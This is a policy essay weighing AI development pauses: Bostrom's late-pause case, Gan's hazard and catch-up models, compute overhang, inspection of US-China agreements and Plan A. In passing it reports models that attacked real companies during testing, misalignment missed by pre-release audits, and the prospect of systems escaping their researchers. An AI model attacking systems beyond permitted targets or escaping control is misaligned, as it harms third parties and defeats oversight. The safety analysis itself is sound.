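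Bostrom takes the feedback argument further and concludes that the best time to pause is late in development. Until artificial general intelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once a developer has the real system but hasn't released it, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for failures while raising its abilities slowly, and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first few weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that, the easier problems would be solved and progress would drop back to roughly its earlier rate for several years, then become very slow. A month of pausing would improve safety the most if it came soon after the system exists. In many of his scenarios, it is worth reaching that point sooner to pause there.

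He wants to hurry partly because he wants to maximise the length and quality of the lives of people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he hopes superintelligence would cure most of what kills them. This reason is unrelated to learning, and someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe doesn't share it, so they have less reason to rush through the early stages.

The main problem with waiting is that a late pause can't reduce the risks people face before it starts. In Bostrom's basic model, any AI catastrophe happens at launch, so a developer can hold a finished system for a year without adding to that risk. This is doubtful because in 2026 several models attacked real companies while their developers were still training or testing them. A system capable enough to bring the rapid progress Bostrom describes might also be capable enough to escape from the people studying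 it.

Gan calculates how strong the case for waiting has to be. The comparison uses a 12-month pause during which the lab moves its research computing to safety work. The lab then resumes its original pace.

| Safety research on the strongest models | Knowledge that still applies to them | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
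| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only if both stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even then, it adds about three points to a benefit of 45. Bostrom's argument would be stronger if research became ten times as productive instead of three times. That is possible, but nobody has measured it either.

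The right time for a late pause is also easy to miss. Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. At the usual rate of learning, an extra month of pausing becomes harmful from month 15.9, because the current system is already very dangerous and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining hazard. If a regulator also wants to keep the hazard below 0.15 a month, and the assumptions in the last row of the table hold, only a 12-month pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 would work, which gives a legislature about ten weeks to act. An earlier pause would let too much of the knowledge fade before the final models arrive, and a later one would begin after the hazard had passed the limit.

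However, Bostrom warns that if nothing visible comes of an early pause, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

Several short pauses might avoid some of these problems. If each new generation of models brings a burst of learning, developers could stop for a few months after each one, while the findings are coming quickly. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors would work a little like this, though the wait would need to be longer if the burst lasted a year.

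### How productive safety research is now

Some recent experiments show how quickly safety research can fix particular problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to make a model safer. The agents proposed and tested training methods and data, looking for changes that improved several safety benchmarks at once and left the model's general abilities largely intact. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and vulnerability to tricks that get around a model's safety rules.

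The agents reduced all ten. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. For example, a model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the humans'.

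Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve their results. If few people need to guide the work, a lab could run many such agents at once, and extra computing power might improve safety more than Gan assumes. In a version of the model where safety research scales with computing power, a one-year pause that moves research computing to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe by 68 percentage points instead of 55. If research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, the same pause cuts it by 21 points.

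A benchmark score is a poor measure of hazard, though. If the kind of deception the benchmark measures accounted for all the danger, and the hazard fell in proportion to the score, closing 85 percent of the gap would add about 1.9 to *S*. If it accounted for a tenth of the danger, the total hazard would fall by 8.5 percent and *S* would rise by only 0.09, which isn't quite enough to justify a year's pause in the earlier example.

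The study's title specifies "well-characterized" failures, meaning ones that people have already described and can test for. Loss of control may well come from another kind of failure. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as it later found when investigating its models' cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise with a deliberate mistake in the set-up, so that a model can't succeed without going outside the permitted targets. Critics of a pause want to preserve this kind of feedback, in which a real system's failure shows researchers which test they need. But the models involved in those incidents would still be available during a pause.

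Anthropic reports another experiment that is closer to the problem of controlling systems smarter than people. AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Anthropic also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. A lab that handed its safety research to large teams of agents might therefore get results faster but have less reason to trust those results.

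Together, these experiments make it likely that a year of safety research would remove much of the danger from failures people can already measure. They are much weaker evidence that the research would reduce the total danger enough to break even, because nobody knows how much of that danger comes from those failures.

### Compute overhang

The calculations for a year's pause assumed that developers would resume at their old pace, but the computing power that builds up during a halt could let them go much faster. Bostrom notes that more efficient methods could also pile up. He adds that the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

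Whether a compute overhang cancels the benefit of a pause depends on how much more dangerous each step becomes when developers hurry. Suppose half of the 1.2 in the earlier example is state hazard and half is step hazard, and developers work twice as fast after the pause. They spend half as long with each system, so the state part falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If hurrying doesn't make the steps more dangerous, the total falls to 0.9. This is why Gan's early pause helps even when nobody learns anything. But if each step is twice as dangerous at double the speed, the step part rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and the total rises to 1.5.

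Research during the pause then has to offset the overhang as well as the hazard of the pause itself. A year that adds 0.3 to *S* lowers the 1.5 to about 1.11, and the hazard of the pause brings the total to 1.21, slightly worse than not pausing. Without the overhang, the same research would have cut the total to 0.99. A year that adds 1.03 still lowers the total to about 0.61. In this example, the overhang raises the gain in *S* needed to break even from 0.1 to about 0.31, so a moderately productive pause would no longer lower the risk, but a very productive one still would.

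Faster development also leaves researchers less time to learn. In Gan's scenario, a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start and then uses all its extra computing power does 18 months' worth of development in about 11, so it finishes only 5.2 months late. By the last step, researchers would have done about 5 extra months of work instead of 12, which at the usual rate of learning would add about 0.45 to *S* instead of 1.03.

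A rule on how development resumes would prevent this. After a one-year pause in Gan's scenario, a lab can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it can use much of the rest for safety research. The rule would be hard to enforce because everyone would be eager to make up for lost time. Inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training from ordinary use, but Gan acknowledges that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. A lab could therefore build a stronger model and call the work safety research.

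The problem also changes with the length of the halt. Companies would probably not keep buying chips at today's rate for models they weren't allowed to train, so total computing power might grow more slowly than Gan assumes. But if the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, each dollar would buy 16 times as much after a decade. A government could let developers use the added computing power in stages over several years. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, the halt lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and by then no government could control how quickly people built them. Preventing that would require limits on training and also, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, on chips and research into more efficient methods.

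## Whether a slowdown can hold among rivals

A halt gives safety researchers time only if rivals don't use that time to build the dangerous system. One company can stop alone, one country can stop all its companies, or the United States and China can stop together. A wider halt leaves fewer rivals free to continue, but it is harder to arrange and verify.

### When one company stops

When a company stops alone, no agreement binds the other developers, and they may all carry on. The company can be late to learn that a competitor has a stronger model, because developers often have a model for some time before releasing it. American AI companies are so close in capability that a leader that stops has perhaps a few months before a competitor passes it. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within that margin, but a year's halt probably would not.

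A company that stops alone still removes the danger from its own next model, and it may slow competitors a little if they were learning from its work. But stopping does not reduce the danger from a competitor that is close behind and less careful.

### When one country stops

A government can require all its companies to slow down and can inspect them, so the developers most likely to continue are foreign. The government can track their progress through released models, satellite images and spying. Its time to respond depends on the catch-up time, which is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's capability once the leader stops.

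Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader's. A follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability and the follower gains 10 points a month, which puts it six months behind. Eight of those points come from the leader's work and two from its own. If the leader stops, the follower gains only 6 points a month once it has closed half the gap (4 from the leader and 2 of its own), and little more than 2 a month near the end. The whole catch-up takes

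ln(1 + 8/2) ÷ (8/60) ≈ 12 months

where 8/2 compares the two sources of progress when the leader stops, and 8/60 is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

Gan's main example also assumes, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. With these two numbers, the model implies that about 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader, but nobody has measured this share. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in about six months.

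Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks for the same reason that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Better security would help too, by reducing how quickly the follower learns from the leader. In Gan's example, halving that rate lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

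A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. In the example, it stays ahead indefinitely if it keeps about 0.86 percent of its computing power on capability research, compared with the usual 50 percent. The share is so low because the follower's research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at full effort. But a leader that keeps only this minimum share on research ends up just slightly ahead, with almost no time to react to a surprise.

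### Limits that lower one country's risk and raise the world's

Some domestic rules make the leading country's AI safer but the world less safe. Gan compares several rules for the leader, assuming the follower races without any. If both countries race, Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe somewhere at 80 percent.

A cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's systems, considered alone, from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the worldwide chance to 97 percent. Making the leader's researchers use older AI models lowers the chance from the leader's systems to 68 percent and raises the worldwide chance to 87 percent. Both rules delay the leader mostly near the end, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two highly dangerous programmes then run at the same time, and the follower does less safety research. Spreading the delay more evenly works much better. If the leader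 puts 5 percent of its computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety throughout, the worldwide chance falls to 41 percent.

These results assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one reaches the top of the capability scale, perhaps because the winner can then defend everyone. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country finishes its own development, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent in the race, and 99 and 97 percent under the two rules that were harmful under the first assumption. Those rules then reduce the risk slightly or not at all, but they no longer increase it.

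The assumption that the first finisher ends the danger matters even more for a unilateral halt. A 12-month halt in which the leader does safety research cuts the worldwide risk from 80 to 29 percent if the assumption holds, but only from 99 to 94 percent if it doesn't. The case for one country stopping alone therefore depends heavily on what happens after it finishes first, which is one of the least certain parts of the subject.

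### When both countries stop

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, so the pause can last longer than the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan estimates that a joint pause would lower the worldwide chance of catastrophe to 27 percent after one year, 7 percent after two and 2.3 percent after three, assuming that whoever finishes first ends the danger.

Either country might cheat by secretly resuming work, the follower to overtake and the leader to get too far ahead to catch. If inspectors find out early enough, the other country can restart too. But compute overhang builds up during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

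Gan uses a simple game to work out when this breaks the agreement. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully scores 3.2, and the one left waiting scores 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, both countries go back to racing and score 1. Cheating is no better than complying when the chance *p* of getting caught in time satisfies

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 2.5

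which gives a *p* of about 32 percent.

At the start, inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheating follower. To have a 32 percent chance of doing so, they need enough monitoring to uncover a secret programme after about 31 months on average. After two years, they have only 5.74 months, and the same chance requires enough monitoring to uncover a programme after about 15 months on average, which costs about twice as much.

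Before monitoring costs, the agreement raises each country's payoff from 1 to 2.5, a gain of 1.5. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to make the pause hold.

If countries also promise to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify that too, the date moves to month 25.5. The pause becomes safer because the follower no longer neglects safety, so Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. This raises the score for cooperating to about 2.6. Countries are then less tempted to cheat, so a 27 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter them, and they will give up as much as about 1.6 for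 monitoring. The agreement can survive until the catch-up time falls to 5.44 months.

If monitoring costs half as much, countries can afford enough of it even when the catch-up time is only 3.45 months. The catch-up time stays longer than that until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 doesn't have time to overtake the leader before the leader restarts.

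| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would pay for enough monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
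| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

All these dates come from an illustrative calibration. Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring, and says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. They can change a great deal with different inputs. Replacing the chosen risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario makes cooperation possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Cooperation fails before month 6.1 because a race would be so deadly that a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join in. The cheat would know this and so would not be deterred.

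A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if governments calculate as the model assumes, but a secret attempt would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would require about six times as much monitoring, which would cost far more than 1.5.

The direction of the change holds despite these doubts. While computing power grows, a fixed lead gives less and less time to respond, so an agreement that is safe when two governments sign it can become unsafe even if neither breaks it. Cheap monitoring matters most when the countries are closely matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and an agreement with it can't begin unless monitoring costs less than in the main example.

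### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* announced the most detailed proposal for a joint halt, a scenario it recommends but does not predict. According to 80,000 Hours, the project gives this scenario, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent a race to superintelligence. They let AI improve under a shared ceiling, which they raise together, and pause around 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. During the pause, which lasts until 2040, huge numbers of these expert-level systems work on safety in guarded data centres, monitored by people and other AI systems. The hope is that this research will lead to designs people can reliably understand or even prove safe. If it doesn't, the pause can continue. Plan A therefore combines the two responses, using the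 pause to allow time for finding safe designs and AI to do most of the research.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two governments would keep track of computing power:

1. **Control new chips.** Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Inspectors from both countries would check that the factories sell only to licensed customers.
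2. **Find the old chips.** Most are in data centres too big to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through sales records, and the AI Futures Project expects them to find about 98.5 percent of the total.
3. **Move the chips to audited sites.** Each country could send auditors to the other's data centres and install equipment to monitor what the chips do. That equipment would take a year or two to develop.

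Developers would also have to publish their research methods, though not the finished models' weights. 80,000 Hours reports that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. The advantage companies would lose by publishing their methods would be worth much more.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the view that a full stop to AI development would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that a new race might then begin in worse conditions. On this view, a full stop would be preferable if the deal were stable and if building more capable AI early on added little to safety. Both conditions are hard to judge in advance.

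A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But Gan's cheat can secretly use its country's whole research programme, including the computing power it adds during the pause. Under Plan A, new chips would go to audited sites, and a cheat would have only the computing power it had hidden. If that were 1.5 percent of the follower's total, and research speed rose with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the follower's own research would run at about an eighth of its normal speed. Catching up in the 60-point example would then take about 26 months instead of 12, if the follower could still learn from the leader as easily.

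The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This doesn't conflict with the figure for catching up with a paused leader, because gaining a decisive advantage is harder. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team remains substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions.

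Publishing research would make secret AI development easier. Plan A also aims to let other companies and countries reach the frontier. This would help prevent a monopoly, but it would also narrow the gap between the two main rivals, leaving less time to respond to cheating. The plan therefore depends heavily on finding the chips.

The plan also addresses compute overhang in an unusual way, by having each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them, and the race would resume with roughly the computing power of 2029. I find this the least believable part of the plan, since each government would have to put what may be its most valuable industry within reach of its main rival. Without it, though, the end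 of the agreement could be more dangerous than never having had one.

### What inspectors can check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods into three groups: those a country can use alone, those that require the rival to admit inspectors, and those that depend on agreements about chips.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with satellite pictures of two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and finds that the announcements don't always match the pictures. Satellite pictures can therefore expose a false claim about construction, but they can't show what the chips inside a data centre are calculating.

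Inspectors can learn more on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that no chips leave. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is well suited to monitoring because it is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it.

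It is harder to tell whether a declared data centre is serving customers or training a stronger model. One option is to limit how fast its machines exchange data. Customers' questions and the model's answers are small, but machines that train a model together have to share very large updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored as one byte each, a full update would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, and ordinary training needs many updates. Developers can use training methods that share less data, so the limit would slow training but not prevent it.

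Inspectors could also pick at random some of the answers generated in the data centre and rerun the calculations to confirm that an approved model produced them. The records used for these checks would need protection against leaks, because they could contain customers' private messages and company secrets. None of these methods would reveal that a researcher had thought of a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips.

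### Where governments and companies stand

Many heads of leading AI companies now say they support some kind of slowdown. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but notes that they don't agree on how to do it.

Amodei's September essay says that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. An agreement would need either to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. The second option makes modest agreements look much more practical. For example, two countries could agree to delay a release by a month without counting every chip, because cheating would gain either of them only about a month.

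President Trump has rejected a slowdown, writing that people exaggerate the danger of AI going rogue and that only China is happy about the idea. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI won't escape human control. Trump's point about China is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to Rice's proposal, which would stop China as well.

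Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in late September to hold talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI".

The channel needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that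 relations between the two countries allow.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expects the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The terms he described include no limit on development.

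An incident channel relies on each country to report its own failures, so it can't verify an agreement to stop, which requires a way to catch a country that is hiding something. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if a runaway AI attack looked like a deliberate one. Shared testing might be more useful in the long run, since the two countries can't stop at the same capability threshold unless they measure capability the same way.

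### Whether a freeze protects the leading companies

Smaller developers suspect that a slowdown would mostly help the companies already ahead. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told WKAR that under an industry-wide freeze the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few developers with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a larger company or close.

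Bellamy is right about a freeze that stops every developer where it stands. But a ceiling at the level of the best existing models would stop the leaders while letting him continue until he caught up. In Gan's example, a developer six months behind needs about a year to do this. The leaders would still have their money and customers, so Frosst's objection would still partly apply.

The Institute for Progress proposes a narrower rule that would take effect only if automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have an incentive to move people and computing power to less dangerous work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would spread the benefits of existing AI more widely, though small developers might face tougher competition for customers.

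Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that paid subscriptions will improve less as a result. To win on that claim, they would have to show that the companies made a deal, and public support for the same idea from several executives is not enough by itself. A company that decides on its own to delay a model has made no such deal, and a company that obeys a law is in a much safer legal position than one that keeps a private promise to its competitors. The suit is therefore a bigger obstacle to a pact among companies than to the legislation Amodei has proposed.

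Perplexity, another AI company, told WKAR that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. That is sensible, although Perplexity also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and a rule can protect both the public and a company's profits. One test is whether the company would accept a rule that let its competitors catch up. Plan A proposes such a rule and predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose it strongly.

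## How a low chance of success changes the comparison

The case for halting AI development depends on more than whether a provably safe design is likely to arrive in time. Developers might make AI safe enough with methods that fall short of proof, and a halt might collapse. A halt that lasted would also keep people from the benefits of safe advanced AI, perhaps for the rest of their lives.

### The chance that development goes well without a halt

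Let *a* be the chance that a way of proving AI systems safe arrives before anyone builds dangerous ones, and let *e* be the chance that unproven methods are good enough if it doesn't. If developers would use a proof method that worked, the chance of a safe outcome under continued development is

*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *e*

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put *a* at 0.05. The optimist thinks training, testing and monitoring have a 60 percent chance of being enough, so *p* is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62. The pessimist gives them a 5 percent chance, so *p* is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or about one in ten. They therefore disagree about whether AI will probably turn out well, even though they agree about proof.

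Much of the actual disagreement about the danger is over *e*. If *a* is 0.05, the 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe that AI researchers typically give implies an *e* of about 0.9 or more. The 75 percent that the AI Futures Project gives for development at full speed implies an *e* of about 0.2. If both sides think proof is very unlikely to succeed, different views about it could hardly explain such a wide gap.

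A person's reason for doubting proof also affects *e*. Someone who doubts it because researchers barely understand what happens inside AI models should have doubts about the other methods too. But someone may doubt it only because nobody can list every way an AI system could do harm. That reason need not count against the other methods, since engineers build safe bridges without such a list.

Research on proof matters most to people who expect everything else to fail, because one extra percentage point of *a* adds 0.95 of a point to the pessimist's *p* but only 0.4 of a point to the optimist's. This is a reason to fund the research with or without a halt.

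### When a halt is better

The following calculation is an original illustration with made-up inputs, and its letters have nothing to do with those in Gan's hazard equation. Score a catastrophe as 0 and safe advanced AI, built without a halt, as 1. Continued development then has an expected score of *p*. The score for a halt depends on three other numbers:

- *h* is the chance that the halt holds.
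- *v* is the value of the halted world on the same scale, including the chance that people build safe advanced AI later.
- *q* is the chance of a safe outcome if the halt breaks and development resumes.

The expected score of a halt is *h* × *v* + (1 − *h*) × *q*, and the halt is better when this is more than *p*. Subtracting *q* from both sides gives *h* × (*v* − *q*) > *p* − *q*. If *v* is greater than *q*, the halt is therefore better when

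*h* > (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*v* − *q*)

The numerator is what people lose by trying a halt that breaks down. The denominator is how much better the outcome is if a halt holds than if it breaks down.

| Who is deciding | *p* | *q* | *v* | A halt is better if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.0975 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Optimist | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 68% |
| Pessimist who counts only expected years of life | 0.0975 | 0.05 | 40/1,400 | Never |

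For the pessimist in the top row, a failed halt cuts the chance of a safe outcome only from about 10 percent to 5, perhaps because less careful developers have taken the lead. Even a halt with a one-in-five chance of holding raises the expected score from 0.0975 to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The optimist would lose 0.17 if the halt broke and gain only 0.08 if it held, so the halt has to be fairly reliable. The required reliability is also sensitive to *v*. If the halted world were worth 0.8, a 49 percent chance of holding would be enough. If it were worth 0.6, which is less than *p*, no halt would be worthwhile.

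In the bottom row, *v* is about 0.03. Even a halt that was certain to hold would be worse than a one-in-ten chance of safe advanced AI. The halt would be better only if life in the halted world lasted more than 0.0975 × 1,400, or about 137 years.

All three people give proof the same 5 percent chance, so that figure can't settle whether to halt.

A halt that breaks can also leave people safer than before if researchers used the time well. In the earlier example of a year's pause, research that added 0.3 to the stock of safety knowledge cut the chance of catastrophe from 70 to 63 percent. With those figures, *p* would be 0.30 and *q* would be 0.37. If *v* is also above 0.30, the halt is better no matter how likely it is to break.

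### What people alive now stand to gain

The 40 and the 1,400 in the table come from Bostrom, who starts by comparing launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the worldwide life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. He also assumes that with a safe superintelligence, medicine would reverse ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

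If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die during the operation but will soon die without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 97 percent depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Bostrom calculates that the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, or to 67 percent if those lives are also twice as good. He considers 1,400 years cautious, since superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. But nobody has reversed ageing in a person, so the figure is a guess about what a technology that doesn't exist could do.

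### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's simplest model, each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage, but about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes that year. The table shows the best delay if launching today would carry a 95 percent risk. The last two columns follow from the same assumptions.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | People alive today who die before launch |
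|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95% | None |
| 0.1% | 16.9 years | 93% | 34% |
| 1% | 31.4 years | 69% | 54% |
| 10% | 15.5 years | 19% | 32% |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 3% | 11% |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.5% | 3% |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for a yearly cut of 1 percent, which is a misprint for about 31.4. A commenter found the error by reimplementing the model, and the equations confirm the corrected figure.

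The best delay is short at both ends of the table because it depends on how many years of life people lose and gain from each further year of waiting. Launching today offers a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years, or 70 years on average. Waiting a year loses about 1.7 of those 70 years, because some people die before the launch, but gives everyone about one more year of ordinary life. If research makes no progress, that extra year doesn't make up for the loss, so it is better to launch now. If research cuts the risk by 0.1 percent a year, the safer launch adds another 1.3 years, for a total gain of about 2.3, so waiting is worthwhile at first. But each further year of research helps only a little, and after 17 years, waiting longer loses as much as it gains.

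When research halves the risk every year, waiting is very valuable at first, but most of the risk is soon gone. After 4.8 years the risk is about 3 percent, and waiting another year would gain about 24 years of expected life but lose about 33. The longest delays come at intermediate speeds, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish quickly.

In general, people in this model should launch once the risk has fallen to

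(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + *s*)

where 0.025 and 0.0007 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *s* is the rate of safety progress. For a cut of 10 percent a year, *s* is about 0.105, so the answer is about 19 percent. If the risk is already lower than that, there is no reason to wait. With no progress, *s* is zero and the answer is the 97 percent from the simple comparison.

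A low chance of proving a design safe can be a reason to launch rather than halt. Someone who expects safety research to achieve nothing and wants only to maximise the expected lifespan of people alive today should launch immediately at any risk below 97 percent.

### How much the distant future counts

That conclusion changes if people care less about years of life that are further away. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes each year count for about 3 percent less than the year before. After also allowing for the chance of dying, the 1,400 years are worth about 32.6 years of life today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18.2. If launching has a 50 percent risk and research makes no progress, launching is worth about 16.3 years, so it is better never to launch. Discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk without progress from 97 percent to 44 percent.

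The same change makes moderate delays far longer when research is slow. If the risk is 95 percent and research lowers it by 0.1 percent a year, the best delay rises from 17 years to 784, which amounts to a permanent halt for anyone alive today.

It also changes the last row of the table on halts. The halted world is now worth 18.2 ÷ 32.6, or about 0.56, instead of 0.03. A halt that was never worthwhile before is now worthwhile if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of holding. Few people could say with confidence whether their discount rate is 0 or 3 percent, so it is unwise to base a decision this large on either figure.

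If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk without safety progress rises back to about 72 percent, even with discounting. Bostrom then adds a preference for safer bets, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. This lengthens most of the delays only modestly. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year would wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of about 21 percent.

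The best launch date also depends on who is choosing. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with no discounting. For someone with the average 40 years left, the best delay is 9.4 years. By the same formula, it is about four months for someone who can expect 10 more years and nearly 13 years for someone who can expect 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

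### Future generations and consent

All these calculations include only people alive now. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the calculations leave out that loss. One forum commenter argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The commenter also objects that the choice of whom to count decides the answer before the calculation begins.

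In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes this objection and adds two more. He says Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences, although many people want humanity to continue after they die. Haggstrom expects most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence.

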